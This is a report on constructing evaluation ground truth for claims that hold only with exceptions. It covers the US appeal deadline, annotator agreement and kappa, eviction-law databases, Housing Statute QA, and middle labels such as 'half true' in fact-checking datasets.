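# Building evaluation ground truth for claims that hold only with exceptions

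## Claims that hold only in some cases, and why a true-or-false key fails them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure what an AI system knows or can do. Each question and its entry in the answer key make up one item. The key, also called ground truth, holds the labels or reference answers that a person or program uses to grade the system's responses. Most keys hold one answer per question. This works well for arithmetic and capital cities but much less well for law, medicine and computer security, because much of what experts in those fields know consists of partial truths. These are claims that hold for some jurisdictions, patients, dates or configurations and fail for others.

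The usual way of scoring is poorly suited to claims that hold only in some cases. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching at least partly, and 40.7% used it alone. Exact matching gives credit only when the response matches the key's entry exactly. Only about a fifth of the benchmarks used any score that allows partial credit.

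### The appeal deadline

The claim "You have 30 days to appeal a US federal civil judgment" holds only in some cases. The deadline comes from Rule 4 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, reproduced in the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026). Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives the losing side 30 days from the entry of judgment to file a notice of appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives every party 60 days if one of them is the United States, a federal agency, or a federal officer or employee sued over official work. So 30 days is the default rule, meaning it holds unless an exception applies, and the government's presence in the case is such an exception. According to the Department of Justice's brief in *United States ex rel. Eisenstein v. City of N.Y.*, the government needs the extra time because it takes longer than a private litigant to decide internally whether to appeal.

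*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on legal errors by language models, uses this deadline as its running example. A user has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. If a model answers "yes" and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A), the rule is real and on the right topic, but the deadline is wrong for her case. The same answer would have been correct if she had lost to a private company.

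Neither "true" nor "false" works as a label for this claim. If the label is "true", a system that gives the Veterans Affairs litigant a flat "yes" earns full marks, even though that answer may lead her to give up on day 40 an appeal that she could still bring. If the label is "false", a system loses marks for telling the other litigant her correct deadline. "False" also gives the claim the same label as "You have 300 days to appeal", which is wrong for both litigants.

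A reader also can't safely infer from "false" that the real answer is 60 days. Irwin Eisenstein sued New York City under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the federal government and in its name. He lost, and filed his notice of appeal 54 days after judgment. In *United States ex rel. Eisenstein v. City of New York* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that the government had never become a "party" because it had declined to join the suit, so the 30-day limit applied and the appeal was too late.

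Certain motions after judgment, such as a timely request for a new trial, also restart the clock for everyone. The Department of Justice's manual instructs its lawyers to follow the 30-day limit when the government is representing a private individual, such as a veteran. A complete answer would run to pages, but almost everyone asking the question needs only the default and the exceptions that could plausibly apply to them, and this can be short. The Eastern District of New York's *Notice to Litigant* (2011), a clerk's form, states the 30 days, the 60 days and the condition separating them in one sentence. The rest of this report uses "oversimplification" to mean leaving out a condition that matters to the person asking.

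### What makes a claim partial

The appeal claim is partial because the rule has an exception. Other claims are partial for other reasons, and the reason affects how a key can account for them.

Whether a claim holds can depend on the place. "You may record a phone call if one person on it agrees" holds under US federal law but not for confidential calls in California, where everyone on the line has to agree. It can also depend on the date. One test question in Taranukhin and Shwartz's paper is whether the "undue burden" test still controls constitutional challenges to abortion restrictions. The Supreme Court adopted that test in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992 and overruled it in *Dobbs* in 2022, so answer keys from 2021 and 2023 should have different answers.

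Some claims, like the one about the appeal deadline, have a stated exception. In medicine, "amoxicillin is a suitable treatment for strep throat" holds unless the patient is allergic to penicillin. In other cases, the question leaves out a fact needed to answer it. Suppose someone asks whether a server running OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, is exposed to Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014. The answer depends on the version and on whether whoever built it left the "heartbeat" feature in, so even an expert on Heartbleed can't answer without knowing both. The author of the key can look up a stated exception and write it down, but when a fact is missing, someone has to revise the question or accept "which version?" as the right response.

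In all of these cases, an expert who knows the missing fact, such as the state, the year, the allergy or the software version, can label the claim as plainly true or false. A key can record such facts as context fields.

Claims that depend on a vague threshold are harder to settle. Rule 4(a)(5) lets a court extend the appeal deadline for a litigant who shows "excusable neglect or good cause". The details of a lawyer's calendar mistake help a judge decide whether it qualifies, but two sensible judges with the whole file could still disagree, because the rule does not specify how much neglect is too much.

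Some claims are unsettled, meaning that valid authorities or evidence conflict, or that none resolves the point. The exception in Rule 4 was unsettled until the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on it in 2009. It depends on whether the United States is a "party", and, as the Department of Justice pointed out in its brief, neither the rule nor the matching statute defines the word. In suits like Eisenstein's, the Third, Fifth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits allowed 60 days, while the Second and Tenth allowed 30. No further fact about a client's case would have shown which reading was right for the country as a whole.

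The line between claims that information can settle and claims that it cannot is less sharp than this suggests. In 2008 the nationwide claim was unsettled, but a lawyer in Chicago, which is in the Seventh Circuit, had a firm answer of 60 days. So an item can cross the line if its author narrows the place, and it can cross again when a court rules. An "unsettled" entry in the key therefore needs a place and a date as much as a "true" entry does.

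### How an answer key gets made

The standard procedure has changed little in decades. According to *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021), a team writes labelling instructions to get the highest possible agreement, and annotators (in the fields at issue here, usually experts) label the items. The team then reconciles conflicting labels by hand or combines them statistically, and treats the result as the "gold standard".

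The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, grants that this makes sense for questions on which people mostly agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird. But a vote discards minority labels without distinguishing plain errors, such as slips of attention, from what Plank calls human label variation. She uses that term for differences that remain when people give their best judgement, because the item is ambiguous or more than one answer is right.

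When a claim is partly true, a majority vote can discard the answer of the annotator whose knowledge bears most directly on it. Suppose three lawyers have to mark the appeal claim true or false. Two handle disputes between companies and mark it "true". The third has sued federal agencies and marks it "false". The key records "true" and omits the third lawyer's answer. Some teams instead drop items with low agreement, which removes the claim from the benchmark altogether.

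Teams usually check the labels first by measuring how often the annotators agree. The plain percentage misleads, because people who label at random will also agree some of the time, and they will agree very often if one label is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

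Kappa's denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that two annotators could have reached, and its numerator is the agreement beyond chance that they did reach. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure based on disagreement. It handles any number of annotators and can weight some disagreements more heavily than others.

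As an example of calculating kappa, suppose two experts each label 100 legal claims "holds" or "exception", where "exception" means that an exception defeats the claim in some cases.

| | Expert B: holds | Expert B: exception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: holds | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Expert A: exception | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two experts agree on 85 + 5 = 90 of the 100 claims, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each expert uses "holds" 90% of the time and "exception" 10% of the time. If they assigned labels at those rates without reading the claims, both would say "holds" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of them and "exception" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

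The gap between raw agreement (0.90) and kappa (0.44) comes from the exceptions. At least one expert flagged 15 claims, but both flagged only 5 of them. When one expert marks an exception, the other agrees half the time. A third annotator who marked all 100 claims "holds" without looking for exceptions would agree with either expert on 90 claims, as often as the experts agree with each other. Raw agreement therefore doesn't distinguish the careless annotator from the careful ones, whereas kappa between the careless annotator and either expert is zero.

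Real data can look worse. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary ophthalmologists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs under a shared grading scheme and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 of the 60, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18. Nearly all the agreement was on "yes". They agreed on "no" for only one dog and disagreed on seven. Calculating agreement separately for each label shows the difference, with 94% for "yes" and 22% for "no". When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the numbers to make the two labels about equally common, while keeping seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

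That sensitivity is also the main complaint against kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that if experts mark most claims "holds" because most claims do hold, kappa gives them no credit for being right. Artstein and Poesio accept this but defend the result. They argue that reliable labelling means being able to tell the categories apart, so when one category is rare, the test is whether annotators can agree on it. Their defence seems right for partial truths, since the exceptions are the reason for building the benchmark. But a single kappa doesn't show where annotators disagree, so the per-label figures should appear next to it. There is also no agreed pass mark, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art". A scale that medical researchers often use would call 0.44 "moderate",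 while content analysts generally want 0.8.

The same correction matters when the annotator is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's responses. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends kappa or alpha, rather than the raw match rate, as the main figure.

Agreement statistics can't detect an exception that everybody forgot. Several of the 85 claims that both experts marked "holds" may be like the appeal deadline, where neither expert thought of federal agencies. Those claims would count as agreement and go into the key as true.

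### Five ways to write the key

Benchmark builders have tried five main ways around the problem. The first is to narrow the question until it has only one answer, for example by naming the court, the date and the parties before asking for the deadline. The second is to leave the claim unchanged and add a middle label such as "half true" or "maybe". The third, which is more laborious, is to put the conditions and exceptions into the key, as Taranukhin and Shwartz do with a "warrant record" for the appeal example. The fourth, preferred by researchers who study annotator disagreement, is to keep the spread of expert answers, often as a soft label that gives the share of annotators choosing each one. The fifth is to grade the whole response instead of labelling the claim, either by expert preference or with a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points.

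Which of these is best depends partly on why experts disagree. If they disagree mostly through carelessness, keeping the spread of their answers preserves noise. If they disagree because the question left something out, a better question would fix it. If the dispute is real, neither a narrower question nor a vote will resolve it. The choice also depends on how often a settled key turns out to be wrong and whether adding context fixes the label in practice. Scoring matters too, because a key can record every exception to the 30-day rule and still be of little use if a flat "yes, 30 days" earns full marks.

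## Narrowing each question until it has one answer

A question about the appeal deadline has a single answer if it includes enough facts. For example, one item could read: "A federal district court entered a civil judgment against you on 2 March 2026. Neither the United States nor any federal agency, officer or employee is a party, and nobody has filed a motion since. How many days do you have to appeal?" The answer is 30. A second item could make the Department of Veterans Affairs the winning party, which changes the answer to 60. Exact matching can grade both items.

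On this view, most partial truths come from badly specified questions, so whoever writes the benchmark should supply the missing place, date and facts. A second lawyer can then reproduce the answer key by looking up the law for the same place and date, and if the two lawyers get different answers, they can go back to the text to find the error. As Taranukhin and Shwartz point out, a dated item remains a valid test of the old law after an amendment, and the builders can add a new item for the new date.

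Asking the same narrow question about many places can also reveal when a system knows only the default rule. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) use 226 yes/no questions about housing law, each asked about up to 48 US jurisdictions. The answers to 183 of them vary by jurisdiction. For each question, they rank the jurisdictions by the probability a model gives "yes", then calculate how often a jurisdiction where the true answer is "yes" ranks above one where it is "no". A model that knows housing law in general but can't distinguish between jurisdictions scores 0.5, the same as guessing, even if its usual answer is right in most states.

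### Coding the eviction law of 59 jurisdictions

The fullest version of this approach is policy surveillance, which comes from public health research. Researchers write a fixed list of questions about the law and answer each one for every jurisdiction, citing the legal text they relied on. The Center for Public Health Law Research at Temple University used this method to build the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC Eviction Laws Database* (2021). Congress had directed the corporation, a nonprofit it set up to fund civil legal aid, to study how eviction laws differ. The Legal Services Corporation's *New Eviction Laws Database Reveals Striking Differences in Eviction Processes* reports that they differ widely, with only four states and Washington, D.C., having "just cause" statutes, which limit the reasons for which a landlord may evict.

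The researchers first fixed the places and the date, coding the law in force on 1 January 2021 in the 50 states, the District of Columbia and eight territories, 59 jurisdictions in all. LawAtlas' *State/Territory Eviction Laws*, the Center's web page for the dataset, gives that day as both the start and the end of the period covered.

They also needed rules about scope. The main dataset leaves out city and county law, which the Center coded separately for a sample of 30 places. Other scope rules are written into the questions, such as one that asks whether a landlord can evict a tenant for endangering property and adds that this includes keeping a pet capable of causing damage. Without that addition, coders might disagree about whether to count a law about dangerous dogs.

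A project can also limit which documents count as law. The Center's coding for CityHealth's *2024 Legal Support for Renters Protocol* (2024) covers statutes, regulations, ordinances and final orders or policies. It excludes non-binding guidance and temporary COVID-19 emergency laws.

Two researchers independently coded every jurisdiction for the eviction database. They could attach a caution note where a "Yes" or "No" needed qualifying. WebJunction's *LSC Eviction Laws Database Job Aid* (2022), a guide for librarians, shows what users see. A red button next to the answer opens an explanation of the law's nuances, and a yellow one opens the citation and legal text.

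For the 2024 renters' project, CityHealth saved time by using a second coder only for the 14 records with a relevant law, instead of coding every record twice. But if the first coder overlooks a law, the record looks empty and nobody checks it.

According to the eviction database's research protocol, the two coders worked in batches, and the share of answers on which they differed fell from 17.74% to 15.37%, 12.51%, 11.00% and finally 9.34%. The team then ran blind checks, in which a researcher codes answers again without seeing the existing ones. The first check found 8.7% disagreement and the second 2.9%.

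Fixing the place and date is not enough. Two researchers with the same question, state and cut-off date at first disagreed on more than one answer in six. Disagreement later fell, probably because coders got better with practice and discussing early disagreements exposed unclear questions. Practice would not remove a real conflict in the law, so the fall suggests that better instructions can prevent much of the early disagreement.

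These rates don't correct for chance agreement, which could matter because many of the database's questions offer a list of options, and leaving an option unticked is in effect a "No". A divergence of 2.9% would mean a kappa of about 0.94 if half of all answers were "Yes", but about 0.69 if only 5% were. The overall rate also doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements cluster on laws with exceptions, the ones of interest here. An audit of LaborBench, another benchmark on state law, found that a settled answer key can still be wrong.

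### What a plain "Yes" or "No" still hides

Even with two coders and caution notes, some exceptions disappear from the database. One reason is that "No" is the answer both when a law's text expressly supports it and when the law doesn't address the question. Readers can tell the two apart only by checking whether the answer has a citation.

The difference can matter a lot to a tenant. Suppose the question is whether a landlord who accepts part of the rent gives up the right to evict the tenant for not paying the rest. If the landlord keeps that right under the statute, that probably settles it. If the statute doesn't cover the question, a court may still decide for the tenant based on earlier cases.

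A second convention leaves out exceptions. One question is whether tenants can still stop an eviction by paying their rent after the court has ruled for the landlord, as they can in some places. The coders answered "Yes" even when the law had exceptions, and added no caution note. A law that denies this chance to tenants with several recent judgments against them would get the same entry as a law that gives it to everyone. This is the same problem as with the appeal deadline, and it arises even though the dataset carefully fixes the place and date.

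Conventions like this one probably also improve the agreement figures. Coders may disagree about whether an exception is important enough to mention, and a rule to always write "Yes" removes that decision. Some of the fall in divergence may therefore reflect clearer reading of the law, and some may reflect rules that stopped coders from recording the difficult part, but we can't separate the two using the published rates.

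Another, less obvious drawback is that narrowing can replace the question a tenant would ask with one a coder can look up. Many of the questions have one answer because they ask about the wording of the law, not about what will happen to a tenant. For example, one asks whether the law requires a court to postpone an eviction for good cause, which a coder can answer by finding the provision. That answer doesn't settle whether a tenant recovering from surgery has good cause, a threshold as vague as "excusable neglect".

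Policy surveillance can use more precise answers than these. The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Codebook for Eviction Laws* (2018), from an earlier study of 40 cities, includes conditions in the possible answers to several questions. On whether a tenant's appeal must put the eviction on hold, coders could choose "Yes, required", "Yes, only if tenant pays rent" or "No". On mediation, "Not mentioned in the law" was a separate option. These choices keep information that the later database's conventions lose. The middle option for jury trials, "Yes, but only under certain circumstances", is less useful because it shows that a condition exists but not what it is.

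### From the database to Housing Statute QA

Heimann and Jacob reused a question set called Housing Statute QA. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) built it from the eviction database in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, to test whether AI systems can find the right statutes and use them to answer questions. The database had yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions that allowed several answers, and free-text questions. Zheng and colleagues wanted only yes/no questions because other answers are harder to grade automatically.

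They kept the existing yes/no questions and split each multiple-choice question into one item per option. "What type(s) of landlord(s) does state/territory eviction law explicitly regulate?" had five options, so it became five items, including one about the landlords of floating homes. This procedure excludes the free-text questions, which is a loss because a tenant often needs a number. The database records that a landlord in Alabama must give seven days' notice, but a yes/no item can test that fact only if the question already states the seven days.

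The result was 6,853 items, each with an answer, a state and at least one supporting statute. Zheng and colleagues also released a larger set of 9,297 items, including some for which they could not find a matching statute. Coverage shrank during the process, and Heimann and Jacob count 46 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, with Kentucky, Minnesota, North Dakota and Pennsylvania missing.

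When Zheng and colleagues split a question into several items, they kept its citations on all of them, and they acknowledge that some of these statutes are irrelevant to the new items. In the database, a "No" with a citation means that the law expressly says no, but in the benchmark the law may be silent and the citation may come from another option. Suppose a state's law lists nonpayment of rent as a ground for eviction and never mentions waste. The item asking whether a landlord can evict for waste would then have the answer "No" and a citation to the clause on nonpayment.

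The caution notes also survived, in a sense. RegLab, the Stanford research group that hosts the dataset, describes it online in *HousingQA*, which lists a "caveats" field containing any qualifications from the original annotations. But the answer field holds only "Yes" or "No", and the prompts RegLab suggests tell the model to reply with one of those words. A model that gave the caveat would gain nothing, and under strict matching it might lose the point. Someone using the database sees the red button next to the answer, but the benchmark's standard prompt and grading do not use the same information.

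Later users can drop the caveat. Heimann and Jacob trained models on these questions using only the answer followed by the citation as the target. That was reasonable for studying how models learn facts buried in standard wording, but the target doesn't distinguish a qualified "Yes" from an unqualified one. Since the dataset already has a caveat field, anyone who wants to know how much the omission matters could start by comparing accuracy on items with and without a caveat.

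All the answers describe the law in 2021. RegLab warns that they are accurate only for that year and advises users to put both the state and the year in the prompt. Including the year keeps the answer key from going out of date, because each question is then about the law in a past year. Heimann and Jacob did this in November 2026, when they headed each question "as of 2021". If someone leaves the year out, a system that answers according to a later amendment will be marked wrong. Even with the year included, a high score is weak evidence that the system can tell a tenant what the law is today.

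The date in RegLab's suggested prompt is also slightly too broad. The prompt asks about the law "in the year 2021", while the database describes the law on 1 January 2021. Washington State gave poor tenants a right to a lawyer in eviction cases that April, so a question about this would have had one answer in January and another in May. The Legal Services Corporation sends users to a separate map for right-to-counsel laws passed after the database's cut-off. Zheng and colleagues took the statutes supplied with the benchmark from Justia, a free legal website. Where Justia had no 2021 version for a state, they used the most recent one, so the text shown to a model may be newer than the answer used to grade it.

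### Too many combinations, and users who leave facts out

One objection to narrowing is that every context field multiplies the number of items. Housing Statute QA has 6,853 items for one date. Answers for five years would take it past 34,000, and separate versions for private landlords and public housing authorities would double that. Legal review of so many items would take a lot of expert time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 expert hours for a benchmark of 250 prompts, or 30 to 60 minutes per prompt. Their estimate covers a much fuller record than a yes or no, so narrowing alone should take less time, but filling in every combination would still be impractical.

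But builders don't need every combination, because most fields make no difference to most questions. The type of landlord, for example, doesn't affect what a state calls its eviction order. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest pairing each prompt with a "near-miss" variant that changes one relevant fact, such as the date or the type of party. Two items on the appeal deadline, one with a private opponent and one with a federal agency, test the exception without covering every possible litigant.

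This answers the objection about cost, but it works only if the builder already knows which facts matter. Like agreement statistics, narrowing a question can't reveal an exception that nobody thought of.

The objection about users is harder to answer. People asking for help often leave out where they live or other facts the answer depends on. The eviction database makes its users choose a jurisdiction. In WebJunction's instructions, the librarian types in the name of the state before seeing any answers. A chatbot has no such step, so it has to detect that the state is missing. If every benchmark question names the state, the benchmark doesn't test this. A system could do very well on all 6,853 items and still give Alabama law to a Colorado tenant who didn't mention the state.

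Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore want benchmarks to give systems credit for asking for missing information. A system that isn't given the jurisdiction can explain the general steps of an appeal and ask for the jurisdiction before giving a deadline. Some benchmarks already include questions that a system should decline to answer. *CiteGuard-RAG* (2026) describes a test set of 150 questions on 18 housing-law documents, of which 27 can't be answered from the document supplied. These questions test a related skill, but a system could be good at detecting that a document lacks the answer and poor at detecting that a tenant's question leaves out the state.

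Defenders of narrowing have a good reply, which is that narrow items can be used to build vague ones. If the state's name is deleted from the questions in Housing Statute QA, 183 of them have answers that vary by jurisdiction, and a system that gives a flat "yes" or "no" to one of these has missed that variation. The other 43 had the same answer in every jurisdiction covered, so a system that insists on knowing the state wastes the tenant's time. The existing answer key shows which group a question belongs to, at least for 2021 and the jurisdictions in the dataset. Without the state-by-state coding, anyone writing a vague question would have to guess whether the missing state mattered.

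The vague version of the question can't keep the yes/no format, because "which state?" is neither yes nor no. A clarifying question also isn't always the most useful response. If a tenant asks whether a landlord needs a specific reason to end a tenancy, and only four states and Washington, D.C., have just-cause laws, a good answer could give the general rule, name the exceptions and then ask where the tenant lives. A key of narrow yes/no answers contains most of the facts needed to check that response, but doesn't include the response itself.

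## Adding a middle label such as "half true" or "maybe"

The easiest way to handle the appeal-deadline claim is to keep its wording and add a third label. The builder doesn't have to look up the law of 50 states or write a separate item for each kind of litigant. An annotator who knows that the 30-day rule has exceptions marks the claim "half true", so it no longer shares a label with "You have 300 days to appeal". A system that answers "true" gets no credit.

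PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, rates political statements on a six-step scale, the Truth-O-Meter, which includes "Half True". Bill Adair, who devised the scale, concedes in Duke Reporters' Lab's *PolitiFact at 15* (2022) that reducing a complex fact-check to "Half True" is subjective, but defends it as a service to readers who may not want to read a 1,000-word article. Brooks Jackson, a co-founder of the rival site FactCheck.org, thought such scales inflexible and too subjective. Adair has a point when a reader is deciding whether to repeat a claim, since "half true" is enough of a reason to stop and check. A benchmark label has to convey more information, because the grading program compares answers only with the label, not with the article.

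### Different things under one label

PolitiFact rates a statement "Half True" if it is "partially accurate" but omits important details or takes things out of context. The next rating up, "Mostly True", is for accurate statements that need clarification or additional information, and the next one down, "Mostly False", is for statements with an element of truth that ignore critical facts. The choice therefore depends largely on whether the missing information is additional, important or critical. Following these definitions, a lawyer who handles disputes between companies might rate the appeal claim "Mostly True", while one who sues federal agencies might rate it "Mostly False".

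PolitiFact has also changed its wording. It once described a "Half True" statement as "accurate" and now describes it as "partially accurate". It also renamed "Barely True" to "Mostly False". PolitiFact's W. Gardner Selby explained that some readers had objected to the old name, and one had pointed out that a barely true statement is still true. PolitiFact Texas applied the new name to its old ratings, so a claim's label in an answer key built from them could change from a kind of "true" to a kind of "false" without any new evidence.

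*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a dataset for testing automated fact-checking, with 4,568 claims that 50 organisations had checked. Annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted, "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label covers true statements that mislead, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. It also covers real conflicts between sources, and claims that omit a recent change. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) gives "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years" as an example of this label. From the label alone, a reader can't tell whether the sources disagree about emissions or the speaker picked the good years.

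Some partial truths get a different label. AVeriTeC's guidelines label a whole claim refuted if the evidence refutes it for part of the period it covers. For example, "Poland has had no terror attacks" is refuted because the evidence shows some after 2015. Annotators could disagree about the appeal claim under these rules. An annotator who reads "you" as "every litigant" would mark the claim refuted, while one who reads the claim as a statement of the usual rule would call it true but misleading.

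PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions paired with research abstracts, has the label "maybe" as well as "yes" and "no". Annotators use "maybe" when a study's findings are mixed, for example when a treatment helps under some conditions but not others. Each question has only one abstract as evidence, so the label describes the results of one study and can be "yes" even when trials on the same question conflict.

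In ContractNLI, which tests whether a contract supports a given statement, "neutral" means that the contract neither supports nor contradicts the statement, usually because it doesn't mention the point. For example, "the supplier may keep copies" is partly true if the contract allows only backup copies of data, but neutral if the contract never mentions copies. The eviction database recorded such silence as "No", while AVeriTeC labels it "not enough evidence". *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) adds "Not enough information" to PolitiFact's six ratings, which keeps missing evidence separate from half-truths.

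The mixture gets worse when researchers pool several organisations' ratings. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) sorts 214,646 fact-checks into "False", "True" and "Not Clear". The "Not Clear" group makes up 19.4% and combines "Mixture", "Half True", "Missing Context" and similar ratings. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, counted 24,869 different rating labels from 1,007 organisations in a similar database and decided not to use them as target labels.

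### Whether fact-checkers agree on the middle

The best-known test, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018), compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which gives false or misleading statements between one and four "Pinocchios". According to *Appendix C*, a supplement to a later study (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), Lim collected 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 from the *Post* on the 2016 presidential candidates, and two raters found 77 claims that both outlets had checked. The outlets agreed fairly often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the range of "Half True" or "Mostly False".

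The abstract of Lim's 2017 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reports a kappa of 0.52 and describes it as much too low for social science. The published figures were 49 agreements out of 77 and a kappa of 0.47, according to The Washington Stand, the news outlet of a conservative advocacy group.

The draft also reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, checked the underlying table and found no claim that one site had rated true and the other false. Lim had split each five-point scale in two, with "Half True" on the true side and "Three Pinocchios" on the false side, so these adjacent ratings counted as opposites. An earlier study by Michelle Amazeen, a communications scholar, had found much more consistency in checks of campaign ads, but it treated every degree of inaccuracy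 as the same, so it didn't count small differences in the middle of the scale as disagreements.

Lee and colleagues' own comparison, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, used a much larger sample. They matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and August 2022. The ratings were identical for 521 of them, or 69.6%. Lee and colleagues then went through the other 228 by hand:

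| Reason for the different rating | Claims |
|---|---|
| The sites use different scales (Snopes has ratings such as "Scam" and "Satire") | 98 |
| The sites focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes had not been able to settle the claim, but PolitiFact did | 13 |
| The sites contradicted each other | 1 |

They conclude that agreement is high, with one real conflict in 749 pairs. That is reasonable if the question is whether the sites contradict each other, but the 59 differences of focus matter for a middle label. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise "False", since salaries hadn't changed since 2009. PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. The sites agreed on the facts but disagreed on whether the budget increase made the claim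 partly true, which is the kind of judgement a graded label requires. If we exclude the differences due to scales, mismatched claims and timing, the ratings differ in 60 of the remaining 581 pairs, or about 10%. The rate may be higher for claims in the middle of the scale, because most fact-checks on these sites end in "False" or "Mostly False", and plain falsehoods are easier to agree on.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) also compared the *Post* and PolitiFact, using statements Donald Trump made as president. For the 109 statements with a rating on both scales, the correlation was 0.45. Agreement was nearly perfect for "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's lowest rating, and fell steadily towards "Half True", where the number of Pinocchios was "seemingly random". The *Post*'s data only included statements with at least two Pinocchios, which probably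 lowered the correlation by narrowing the range of scores.

Markowitz and colleagues also report almost complete agreement on whether statements were true or false. Part of their evidence is that only one of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated "True" or "Mostly True" appeared in the *Post*'s list of false and misleading ones. But that list contained no true statements, so a statement's absence might only mean that the *Post* never checked it. More direct comparisons with Snopes and FactCheck.org found no disagreements on truth or falsity, but only 8 and 21 statements overlapped, respectively.

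The studies' results differ mostly because they count different things. Fact-checkers rarely disagree about whether something is wrong with a claim, but they often disagree about how wrong it is. Someone who only wants to sort plain falsehoods from plain truths can rely on their ratings, but a benchmark of partial truths would consist mainly of the claims they rate least reliably.

AVeriTeC's figures don't show whether a single, broader middle label does better. When a second group of annotators redid 100 claims, Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a kappa of 0.619. This version of kappa assumes that random guessers would use all four labels equally often, which puts chance agreement at 25% and implies raw agreement of about 71%. Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for how common each label is, was 0.503. The paper doesn't report agreement by label, and 100 claims would be too few to measure it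 for the conflict label, because only 6% to 8% of AVeriTeC's claims have that label and a typical sample of 100 would contain about seven.

The re-annotated claims were also easier to agree on than real-life claims, because they had already passed a check for agreement. If two annotators gave a claim different verdicts, new annotators repeated the work, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed.

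### How the label gets lost

A middle label only helps if later users keep it, and many don't. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) studied whether language models correct mistakes or abandon right answers when another assistant disagrees with them. They built 1,989 yes/no items from three expert-annotated sources: 890 from PubMedQA, 299 from SciFact (a set of scientific claims) and 800 from ContractNLI. To get yes/no answers, they dropped items labelled "maybe" in PubMedQA and "neutral" in ContractNLI. Dropping "maybe" removed 110 of PubMedQA's 1,000 expert-labelled questions.

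That was a sensible choice for their purpose. With two possible answers, every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a model starts with 90% of its answers right, revising raises its accuracy only if it is more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. In the main test, all five models lost accuracy when the other assistant was described as an expert, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Adding "maybe" to the key would complicate this calculation.

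But the choice limits what we can learn from the result about partial truths. In these items a dissenting expert is either right or wrong. When a claim has an exception, the expert may be pointing to the exception, and the model should then qualify its answer instead of keeping or reversing it. Dropping "maybe" removes the questions most likely to test this. Dropping "neutral" matters less, because most of those items are about contracts that don't answer the question, though it also removes a test of whether a model notices that.

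Other projects exclude or narrow the middle label in less obvious ways. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) checks a model's ratings of misleadingness against 2,159 PolitiFact verdicts, none of them "Half True". *AMREx* (2024) describes AVeriTeC's conflict label as covering claims with both supporting and refuting evidence, which leaves out true statements that mislead by omission. Schlichtkrull and colleagues themselves discarded all claims with the conflict label when they trained the part of their baseline system that judges whether evidence supports a claim.

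Standard scores give developers little reason to get a middle label right. In *ClaimCheck*'s (2025) comparison, the best system gave the correct verdict on 75.2% of AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. Only 7.6% of those claims have the conflict label, so a system that never used it could still score 92.4%.

### Which half is true?

Even if everyone kept the label and agreed on it, the Veterans Affairs litigant could not tell from "half true" that the exception covers her, and someone who lost to a private company might take the label to mean that there is still time. The label leaves out the condition, the other deadline and how common the exception is. A system can also earn full marks by answering "half true" even if it has not learned that Rule 4 mentions the government.

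Defenders of middle labels can reply that this standard is too high. The label could simply show the builder which claims need a narrower question, a written exception or another expert. Annotators wouldn't need to agree much for this use, because a claim would go to review if any of them picked the middle label, even if a colleague would have chosen "Mostly True". A false alarm takes only some of the reviewer's time.

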